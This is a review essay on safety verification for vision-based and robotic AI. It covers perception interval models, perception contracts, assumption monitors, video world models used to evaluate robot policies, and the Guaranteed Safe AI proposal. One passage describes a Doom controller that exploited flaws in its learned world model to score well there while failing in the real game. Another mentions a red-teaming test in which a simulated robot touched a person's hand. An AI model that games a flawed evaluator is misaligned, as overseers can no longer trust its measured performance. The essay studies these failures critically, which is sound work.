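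Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not label them. They classed an environment as changed only if the 99 percent interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the 58 to 100 percent range that the model checker had calculated. But a shift can move error probabilities outside the model's intervals without lowering the success rate that far. Since the noise was simulated, they could have calculated the true error probabilities for any shift and checked whether these lay inside the model's intervals.

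They suggest 0.5 as one possible threshold for accepting an environment. But in a separate test of tile sizes, apparently on data from the original environment, the confidence was only 0.31 to 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected that environment.

The MountainCar experiment used a real vision network and added random noise to its input images. The model checker computed a success probability of 99.91 percent from two starting states. In both, the car was already on the final slope, at or near its top speed, and about three or four steps from the goal. The usual task starts with the car at rest in the valley.

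For validation, Peper and colleagues collected 50 new runs with the same level of image noise. They did not test a changed environment, so their only evidence that the method detects a change comes from the task without a camera. Noisier images would have been an obvious test. On one example image, raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.25 increased the position error from 0.25 to 0.46, about a quarter of the track's length.

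### The median of the tiles

All the reported confidences are medians over tiles. With 576 tiles, 287 could have a confidence of zero and the median could still be 0.7. A change in the environment may well affect only some states. TaxiNet, for example, failed near a runway junction and when the aircraft's shadow entered the picture, and either problem might not show up in a median over the whole runway.

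Peper and colleagues chose the median because some tiles have little validation data. These tiles get low confidence even if nothing has changed, as in the last row of the table above, so the lowest confidence across tiles may reflect only a shortage of images. They add that the median is robust to outliers, represents at least half of the states, and separated the original environment from the shifted ones.

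The starting belief makes the problem worse. It treats every set of probabilities as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary estimate to each of the 11 error ranges. In one of their examples, a tile has 28 new estimates, all in four of the ranges, so the posterior assigns, on average, 18 percent of the probability to the seven empty ranges. More images would correct this, but the median hides both the tiles with too little data and those where the errors have changed.

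The accompanying theorem does not support using the median. It requires every error probability to lie inside its interval at once, and Peper and colleagues present it as a guarantee for their most conservative method, which takes the lowest confidence of any tile. Even the lowest confidence can be far too high. If each of 576 tiles independently had a confidence of 99 percent, the lowest would be 99 percent, but the chance that every interval contained its error probability would be only 0.3 percent. Checking fewer tiles would help, and they suggest focusing on the states that matter most to the safety calculation.

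### Wider intervals for a braking car

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of interval model earlier, in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. Their car brakes when a detector recognises an obstacle, so the model needs only the probability of detection in each range of distances. They did not test the model in a changed environment, but they took two precautions that the published procedure of Peper and colleagues lacks.

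One way to make every interval correct at once with the stated probability is to divide the error allowance, α, among all the ranges of distance. Peper and colleagues divide α among the errors within a tile but not among the tiles. At 5 percent per tile, the expected number of tiles with a faulty interval could be as high as about 50 of MountainCar's 1,008.

The other precaution allows for changes in the success rate within a range. In one test, Cleaveland and colleagues simulated a detector whose success rate rises from 38 percent at 40 metres to 62 percent at 30 metres. An accurate interval around the average of 50 percent could exclude the true rate at both ends. They therefore fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to all the data and widen each interval in both directions by the amount the curve changes across the range.

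They also tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with a neural object detector. They built the model from 181,000 images from 500 slow approaches, then ran 500 braking tests from 50 metres at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them. For every range width they tried, the model's bounds on the probability of safety contained the 95 percent confidence interval from the tests. Without the widening, they did so only for narrow ranges. An earlier method that used the observed detection rates without intervals never produced bounds that contained the true probability.

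The guarantee requires the fitted curve to change at least as much as the true detection rate within each range. If glare blinded the detector only between 22 and 24 metres, for example, a smooth curve could miss most of the drop in detection rate. Cleaveland and colleagues say the condition largely held in their tests and leave the theory for future work.

### The error a proof can tolerate

A perception contract starts from the errors a safety proof can tolerate, unlike an interval model, which starts from the errors a vision system makes. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a set of pairs, each with a true state and an estimate. If the system is in the true state of any pair and acts on that pair's estimate, it must preserve the property that keeps it safe. For example, a car in the middle of its lane and pointing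 straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge.

The contract divides the safety argument into a proof and a test. The proof shows that the car is safe if its vision system satisfies the contract. Engineers can only test whether the vision system does so, because the camera has no exact specification.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) express the contract as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates for each state. *Conformance* requires the vision system's estimate to lie in M(x) for every state x under every condition in a declared set. *Correctness* requires the system to remain safe whichever estimate in M(x) it receives. Larger sets of permitted estimates make conformance easier and correctness harder, as a larger tolerance does for a surrogate.

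They estimate conformance from random samples and bound the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, as Ma and colleagues did for starting states. Limiting this error to 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 samples. The inequality requires the contract to be chosen in advance, but the published algorithm fits it to the same samples. A separate test set would avoid this problem.

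If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the set of conditions and fits a new contract. It stops when it finds either conditions under which the proof succeeds or a counterexample that violates the safety requirement. Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to a simulated aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates. For the landing system, it identified a low sun as a possible danger. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to proofs that a system converges on its target.

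A contract is convenient when the environment changes, because the engineer can test new images against the same limits without repeating the proof. However, a single estimate outside the limits violates the contract, even if such estimates are rare. An interval model can allow for rare large errors, but its validity then depends on how often they occur.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

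No test before deployment can settle an assumption about conditions that nobody has yet encountered. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) therefore combine a proof made before deployment with a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions during operation. They also verify the monitor with a second proof, because software between the sensor and the monitor can change the format of the data, and an alarm from an unverified monitor might not correspond to a violated assumption.

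Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, proposed using an algorithm to analyse the system and derive assumptions about the environment that guarantee correct operation and that a monitor can check efficiently. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described the idea earlier and said the assumptions should ideally be as weak as possible. If a proof assumed dry roads, for example, the monitor would raise an alarm in every shower, even if the car could brake safely in light rain. The 2016 paper also reported that deriving such assumptions had worked only in simple cases.

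Like the work on taxiing mentioned earlier, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives conditions of this kind for the outputs of a vision network. It calculates the weakest assumption about those outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe, without analysing the network itself.

Monitoring a perception contract is harder because the monitor needs the true state. Astorga and colleagues propose doing it in special settings, such as a test track with extra position sensors. This can reveal violations that watching for accidents would miss. An error may do no harm to a slow car on a dry road but still violate the contract, which must also keep the car safe at higher speeds and on wet roads. During ordinary operation, a system can use a contract in reverse to calculate which true states could have produced the current estimate.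 *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this, then uses a measure of risk to correct the estimate.

### Combining uncertain monitors

A proof usually has several assumptions, and a monitor often can't determine with certainty whether one holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give each assumption its own monitor, which outputs a probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate the monitors so that, for example, when a monitor outputs 80 percent, its assumption holds about 80 percent of the time. If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to get a combined confidence is to multiply the two probabilities.

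For the product, they prove that if it equals x and the monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂),

provided x is larger than both errors. A combined confidence of 90 percent with calibration errors of 5 percentage points therefore guarantees only 72 percent.

The theorem requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. Each monitor must also provide all the relevant information about its own assumption, so that knowing the combined confidence adds nothing. Ruchkin and colleagues say that independence was approximately true in their experiments, but they warn about assumptions that fail for a common reason. A common cause is most dangerous when a proof needs only one of two assumptions, such as one working sensor out of two. If each sensor works 90 percent of the time, independence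 implies that at least one works 99 percent of the time, but if they fail only in fog, and always together, the true figure is 90 percent. When a proof needs both assumptions, a common cause makes the product of the two confidences too low, which is the safer error.

Tests of the method used a mountain car and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Some runs violated the proof's assumptions because the hill was too steep or one of the underwater vehicle's fins was stuck. One monitor estimated whether the system's state was among those the proof covered, and the other checked recent measurements against the model of motion. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

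| Method | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The Bayesian combination needs data from both monitors running together, while the product lets engineers develop each monitor separately. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded 18 percent of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6 percent of the time, so a correct alarm usually meant real danger.

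High confidence was less reliable. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the car's results by reported confidence, the product overstated the chance of success by 18 percentage points in the worst group. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle, but for the car it remained at about 18 points. The car's motion monitor became more cautious on average, but less so when it reported a confidence of 90 percent or more. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning and not as the final test of safety.

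The experiments used a random half of the data to calibrate the monitors and the other half to test them, so both halves contained the same kinds of failure. The results do not show whether the monitors would stay calibrated in an environment with a new kind of failure.

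## Robots tested inside learned video models

The surrogates for taxiing and braking generated only the camera image, and known equations of motion supplied the next state. Nobody has such equations for everything a robot arm might touch, so engineers train world models that learn the motion too. These models take recent observations and a proposed action and predict what the sensors will record next. Engineers can predict further ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model as the latest observation. The coverage assumption then has to hold for every action a controller might choose, including actions absent from the training data.

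### The learned game without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, showed how a controller can exploit a model that fails this condition. In their task, from the video game Doom, monsters throw fireballs at the agent from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to use the action and the history to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game.

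In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the learned model from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. No movement does this in Doom itself. The controller could also read the model's internal memory, which made such flaws easier to find.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in Doom, where random play scores 210.

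| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, mode collapse left a coverage gap: the learned monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. A controller trained in this model did slightly worse in Doom than random play. Raising the temperature widened the range of futures the model generated, much as a wider latent range does for a camera surrogate, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Scores in the learned game fell as the temperature rose, so only tests in Doom could identify 1.15 as the best setting.

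### Why recorded runs miss these errors

The usual test of a world model gives it a recorded history and action, then compares its prediction with the next recorded frame. This tests only actions that appear in the recordings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a dataset may contain many views of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action in it. Held-out games of random play would have had the same limitation as the training games.

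A planner also tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose a model scores 999 out of a thousand plans correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is dangerous. A test on randomly chosen plans would find the model 99.9 percent accurate, but a planner that compares all thousand would choose the dangerous one every time.

Errors can also grow as the model predicts from its own predictions. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after k steps is at most

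ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the limit is 0.1 if L is 0.9 and 11.6 if L is 1.1. A test that restores the recorded history at every step estimates ε but gives no information about L.

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) forecast future images and pass them to a classifier that estimates whether the robot is safe. Over long horizons, the forecasts can drift so far from the classifier's training images that its risk estimates become unreliable. In tests on a simulated car, a cart pole and small physical racing cars, adapting the classifier to the drifted images kept its accuracy high.

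### Predicted and real success rates

Robot developers use video world models to compare policies, which are controllers that turn camera images and an instruction into actions. Each test starts from one real image. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the resulting video, and the policy uses that video to choose its next action. A person or another AI model then judges whether the robot completed the task.

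The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used the video generator Veo 2 to test robot policies in simulation. They compared eight policies for a two-armed robot on five tabletop tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction and generated episodes of eight seconds each. The whole study also included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their real success rates.

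The team then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, small or large soft toys, or unfamiliar objects for the robot to handle, and recreated these changes with real props. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of change. With only four points, unrelated numbers drawn from normal distributions would have a correlation at least that high about 7 percent of the time. The simulator also simulated contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

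Other models err in the opposite direction, making tasks too easy. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, describe models that predict a successful lift after a missed grasp. They attribute this to successful demonstrations containing few examples of what follows a mistake. They included 71 hours of simulated data with varied failures in a training set of about 6,486 hours. Including the failures changed the best-fit line from y = 0.76x + 18.41 to y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate and y is the predicted rate, both in percent. Even with the failure data, a policy that never succeeds in reality would have a predicted success rate of about 10.5 percent.

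*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that both models it tested made tasks easier for the policies, but it used only five real runs for each task and policy. The table adds results from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026), *DreamTrue* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026), which uses touch as well as vision.

| Study | What it compared | Reference | Correlation |
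|---|---|---|---|
| Veo simulator | 1 policy, 4 kinds of changed scene | Real robot | 0.86 |
| *ProWorld* | 3 policies, 4 tasks | Real robot | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | Real robot | 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | Several policies, 20 real trials each | Real robot | 0.877 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks, 60 scenes per pair | Real robot | 0.885 (average over tasks) |
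| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies, 3 tasks, 2 difficulty levels | Physics simulator | 0.937 (rank correlation) |

These figures come from tests of unequal difficulty. In the Veo and *ProWorld* tests, the policy responded to the generated images, so an early error in the video could change what the robot did next. That could not happen in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue*, which gave the model a sequence of actions that the policy had already chosen.

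### Why a good ranking does not validate a safety bound

Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and it equals 1 for any upward-sloping line, even if the model's predictions are far too low. Suppose three policies cause harm in 2, 4 and 8 percent of real runs, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percent. The correlation is 1, but if the safety requirement allows harm in at most 1 percent of runs, all three policies pass in the model despite failing in reality.

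Several of these studies also report the mean maximum rank violation. A policy's maximum violation is the largest difference in real success between it and any policy that the model misranks against it. The score is the average of these maximums over all the policies. The order in the example above is correct, so the score is zero, the best possible.

The *ProWorld* results show that correlation is not very sensitive to systematic error. Training on failures cut the predicted success rate of a policy that never succeeds from 18.4 to 10.5 percent, but raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95.

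A model can predict a robot's success rate accurately and still be wrong about individual runs. If a robot fails in ten of 100 runs and the model predicts failure in ten different ones, the two rates match although the model missed every real failure. Errors can also cancel across policies and tasks. The success rates predicted by *DreamTrue* were off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, but its average bias was only 0.42 points because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled.

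Task success is also a poor measure of safety. In one generated scene from the Veo study, the robot obeyed the instruction "close the laptop" while scissors lay on it. A score for closing the laptop would count that as a success. Even if a policy caused no harm in 90 independent real sessions, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of harm would be 3.3 percent.

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) argues that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but still help developers rank policies. A safety bound, however, needs evidence of how often and by how much the model understates danger.

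### Warnings from a model of normal operation

A world model can also monitor a robot at work. Ward, Ho and colleagues (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026) trained a small world model on normal runs of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. The model predicts a range of possible next observations, and a wide range suggests the situation is unlike the training data. The monitor raises an alarm if this uncertainty, smoothed over time, exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction.

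The model learned from 83 normal runs. Another 14 were split at random, seven for setting the monitor's threshold and seven for testing it. The test also included nine runs that ended in failure, mostly because the robot dropped the cable. Averaged over 32 such splits, the monitor correctly classified 95.1 percent of failures and 87.9 percent of normal runs. In one run, uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell. It also tended to rise during harmless aborted grasps, because the training runs contained few of them.

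Nine failures are too few to establish a low miss rate. Even a monitor that caught all nine could miss up to 28 percent of such failures, at 95 percent confidence. Like the autoencoder monitors described earlier, this one limits false alarms but not missed failures, because Ward and colleagues calibrated it on normal runs. They also acknowledge that their data violate the method's exchangeability assumption. The guarantee in *Foresight* (2026), which monitors longer tasks, also covers only false alarms.

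### Hazards that the camera does not show

Some dangers don't show up in camera images until it is too late to avoid them. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested two of these on a robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. In the other, it tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice and had to avoid a spill. For each task, they compared a world model that used only an ordinary camera with one that had an extra sensor.

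In the wax task, a colour image does not reliably show whether the wax is currently too hot, a problem called an estimation gap. The robot's normal controller left the pan on the hotplate, and a safety filter trained inside the world model had to take over and lift it in time. With the colour camera alone, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

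A check on recorded images could have revealed the problem. Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each sensor removes. For the wax, the estimate was 22 percent for the ordinary camera and 80 percent for infrared. The two were much closer in classification accuracy, at 87 and 97 percent, because most of the images showed safe states.

They also trained a model that received only colour images but predicted infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared sensor. It acted earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at more varied temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating, although it still could not determine the wax's temperature.

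In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the camera image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The camera-only safety controller learned to stop inside the zone, where the vehicle overheated without producing an image that the model associated with failure.

A world model could reproduce every colour image in these tasks exactly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about safety. When a model learns its own state from images, covering the images is enough only if they contain the information that determines safety. The taxiing proofs avoided this problem because they tracked the aircraft's position and heading, which determine whether it is on the runway.

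### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

In the rice task, the camera shows a spill once it happens but does not show beforehand whether the bottle is full, which makes spills hard to predict. Before each short sequence of movements, the world model predicts the outcome and estimates the probability of a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated this probability at below 20 percent for more than half of the sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model gave an estimate that low for only one sequence that caused a spill.

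Kim and colleagues used those 50 spills to choose a threshold above which the robot must stop. They accepted missing 12 percent of spills. Under the conformal rule, the threshold is the sixth lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities, so the predicted probability for a new spill has a 6/51, or 11.8 percent, chance of falling below it. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 with touch.

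The guarantee is that if a sequence of movements would cause a spill, the robot has at most about a 12 percent chance of carrying it out. Because the calibration runs were failures, this limits missed failures, whereas Ward's threshold limits false alarms. The guarantee could become invalid with a different bottle or policy, because the calibration spills might no longer be representative.

In new trials, each version spilled rice from 7 of 50 full bottles, a spill rate of 14 percent, which was close to the target. With empty bottles, the robot completed the harmless pouring motion in 9 of 50 trials using the camera alone and in 30 of 50 using touch.

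The camera-only version permitted 16 pours, of which 7 (44 percent) spilled rice. The version with touch permitted 37, of which 7 (19 percent) spilled rice. Both versions satisfy the same kind of guarantee, so the guarantee does not mean that 88 percent of permitted pours are safe.

The guarantee also does not provide evidence that the world model is accurate. A model that assigned risks at random could satisfy it by blocking about 88 percent of pours, whether safe or not. A better model lets the robot do more of its job at the same miss rate.

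### Searching the model and replaying the results

Tests like these start from hazards that somebody thought of. A falsification procedure uses the model itself to look for cases where its predictions fail:

1. Before searching, fix the safety claim, the model version, the permitted starting conditions and actions, and the difference between prediction and reality that counts as an error.
2. Search for action sequences that the model rates as risky or uncertain, for example by training several copies and looking for sequences on which they disagree. Include sequences that it confidently rates as safe and highly successful.
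3. Replay each sequence from the same start on the real system, or in a trusted simulator if the real test would be dangerous. Repeat it several times, because small differences in contact can change the outcome. Then let the controller respond to what happens, to test the whole loop.
4. Record the first step at which prediction and reality part. Give the model the real history up to that point and ask for the prediction again. If it is now correct, the cause was accumulated error. If it is still wrong, the model has misjudged that action or lacks information about the state.
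5. Repair the cause by adding the replays to the training data, adding a sensor or narrowing the permitted actions.
6. Search the repaired model again, then test it on new starting conditions that played no part in the repair.

Searching only for uncertainty would miss the model's confident errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, call the result a "predictive safety illusion" when such a model serves as a safety checker. For example, the learned Doom game predicted near-perfect survival at low temperature. A suspiciously high score in the model is therefore a good reason to replay a sequence.

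Many video models can generate several futures from the same start and actions, so one video that lacks the real outcome does not confirm a coverage gap. If the real outcome appears in none of 299 independent videos, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the model gives it a probability below 1 percent. The model might still be able to generate the outcome, which matters for a proof that covers every possible future. A risk estimate based on sampled videos is misleading either way.

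A retrained model needs new tests because it has new errors. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a similar cycle for harder tasks, in which the agent acts in the real environment, adds the results to the training data and trains again. The last step also needs randomly chosen runs to estimate a failure rate, because failures are overrepresented among cases found by searching for them.

Of these studies, the Gemini Robotics team's red-teaming test comes closest to the first half of this procedure. The team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and used a language model to filter out cases where the request or the image alone settled what was safe. They then ran a policy in the Veo simulator. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The team recreated this scene and the one with the laptop using real props, and the robot behaved in the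 same unsafe way. These replays confirmed dangers that the simulator had predicted, but finding dangers it missed would require replaying scenes it had shown as safe.

### How much evidence reaches real operation

*Towards Safe World Models* reviews 163 works and sorts evidence into four levels. Model-level evidence concerns predictions, and planning-level evidence concerns the actions a planner chooses based on them. Behaviour-level evidence comes from what the system does when it acts, and operational evidence comes from monitoring, recovery and updates during sustained use. The review says one of its main limitations is that few studies trace a prediction through to its consequence. It gives no count for each level, so it supports the judgement that such evidence is rare but can't be used to estimate a percentage.

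The wax and rice experiments come closest to such a trace, since they show how missing information led to a wrong prediction and then to a pan left on the heat or spilled rice. Their evidence is at the level of behaviour and comes from two controlled tasks. The Veo comparisons also include real robots, but mostly measure task success over a few seconds. The cable monitor provides some operational evidence about detection, but its test used recorded runs with a human operator in control and triggered no recovery.

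For sustained operation, the review lists measures such as how long an alarm is delayed, how often the system has to intervene, how long recovery takes and whether an update brings back old failures. A correlation between predicted and real success rates does not measure any of these.

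## Guaranteed Safe AI and world models for open environments

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek safety guarantees for AI systems in city driving, medical diagnosis, the design of DNA sequences and other settings far less controlled than a robot arm's tabletop workspace. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can overlook failures that an adversary later finds. They compare AI with bridge building, where about 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

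### A model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not. Either result holds only relative to the world model.

In the formal definition, the world model is a function m that takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A set with one member describes chance events with known odds, while a larger set describes Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown.

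Suppose a delivery robot fails to stop in time for 2 percent of the pedestrians who step in front of it. If the model gives each pedestrian a 1 to 5 percent chance of stepping out, the verifier uses the upper figure and bounds the chance of a collision at 0.1 percent per pedestrian. If the model sets no range for that chance, the bound rises to 2 percent.

The coverage assumption now concerns distributions instead of images. For every state the system can reach and every action it can take, the true distribution of what happens next must belong to m(s, a). Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that the model should represent all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. But the formal definition in their appendix omits this condition. It requires only that the verifier's result for the given model fall in a permitted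 range, so a system could satisfy the definition with a valid proof about a false model.

### From black-box simulators to the laws of physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5. The right-hand column of the table gives the kind of evidence that could support each level.

| Level | World model | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | Tests of the whole system |
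| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Comparison with new observations |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The audit, and tests of the models' predictions |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | The proof, and measurements of the starting conditions |
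| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No evidence about the world needed |

The ranking reflects how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded, not how likely it is to succeed. One system can combine several levels. For example, the taxiing proof used hand-written equations for the aircraft's motion and a Level 1 model for its camera.

At Level 4, an abstraction is sound only if, whenever a state in the model represents a real state, everything the real system could do next corresponds to something the model allows. This is the coverage assumption, but it must be proved rather than tested. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the contents of human cells, which somebody has to measure.

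For environments too complex to model by hand, proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest having language models write the world model as a program, or learning a probability distribution over many possible theories from data. With more computation, approximate methods for learning this distribution get closer to the correct one given the data. But the distribution includes only the theories under consideration, so if none of them allows for ice on a warehouse floor, more computation will not add that possibility.

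### Coverage without a fixed list of variables

The runway tests always compared images of 128 pixels, but in an open environment the tester must first decide what to record. A warehouse model with no variable for ice may match every recorded robot position until a robot skids, so checking that position errors stay within a tolerance would not reveal the omission beforehand.

People also adapt to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes a long road test, but other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. In the delivery example, pedestrians might learn that the robot nearly always stops and begin to step out 20 percent of the time. The collision rate would then be 0.4 percent, four times the first bound. The second bound would still hold because it does not depend on pedestrians' habits. Other AI systems could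 adapt in the same way, and faster.

The system's own choices can also take it outside its data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot, trained mainly in one corridor, that finds a promising shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts, which the robot has never observed, also use that route. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and say that engineers should assume the distribution will shift. Such a shift would undermine any conformal bound calibrated on past runs.

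### Audits, sets of models, narrow domains and fallbacks

Proponents have several answers to these difficulties, and each needs its own kind of evidence. One is to make the model readable so that experts can look for omissions. A tester can measure an audit's success rate by removing known hazards from a model and counting how many of the omissions the auditors notice. Two teams working independently can also estimate how many omissions they have both missed. If one team finds 30 omissions, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. Together the teams have found 38, so about 12 remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to notice the same obvious problems.

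Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Delgrange describes a related method in reinforcement learning, which keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them.

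To test such a set, engineers could publish its probability ranges in advance and compare them with observed frequencies at new sites, including sites where people have had months to get used to the system. They should also report how wide the ranges are, since wide ranges are easy to satisfy. A single event cannot refute a range of probabilities, so the test needs repeated trials in similar conditions. This is a harder problem, because an unprecedented situation provides only one trial.

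A narrower domain has fewer relevant variables. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with products such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in permitted locations. The restriction would have to withstand attackers' attempts to get round it. Separate evidence would have to show that it prevents the harm, since a synthesiser that rejects every listed pathogen might still make a dangerous unlisted one.

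The remaining answer is a runtime monitor with a fallback, as in the taxiing systems described earlier. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the backup system has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, which shortens the period the proof has to cover. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof over n steps supports a real-world success probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

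The value of ε has to come from evidence about the environment, because the formula does not supply it. An independent team could test the monitor and backup together by breaking assumptions without telling the designers which ones, then recording how often the system reaches a safe state in time. This would work for a car that can pull over, but it would help less where the harm appears long after the action, as with a DNA sequence that a laboratory has already shipped.

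### World models written as programs

A program is easier to inspect than the weights of a video model. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn plain-language rules into a program that calculates the next state. They accept the program if it has the right format and runs on a set of test cases without breaking declared invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

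They tested the method on three small simulated worlds, including a hospital queue, whose correct rules they had written themselves. The accepted programs matched those rules exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each state directly made at least one error in every run. A program with the right rules applies them the same way at every step, so it doesn't accumulate errors as learned video models do.

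But the checks do not establish that the rules are right. When a small language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none was correct on all its branches. For example, a program that wrongly assumes waiting patients never get worse could still satisfy the invariant that no queue has a negative length. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that their checks certify that a program is consistent with the invariants, not that it matches the true dynamics. They call a world with subtly wrong rules a "confidently-wrong teacher". They also limit the method to states made of named variables, so something else has to convert camera images into those variables.

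Delgrange goes further and proposes generating such programs while an agent explores. A language model would write a program describing the new surroundings, and a model checker would test it against the specification and return counterexamples for the next revision. The agent would also estimate the model's error in each region as it collects data, and the verifier would mark poorly explored routes as uncertified. This would keep the robot off the forklift shortcut. The method would be less reliable in a familiar corridor where traffic has just changed, because the old data would still support the old model. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiment on the whole system.

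### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, under Dalrymple's direction, had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning systems that would use them, and applications. ARIA hoped to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that the applications strand had nine research teams across the UK in April 2025.

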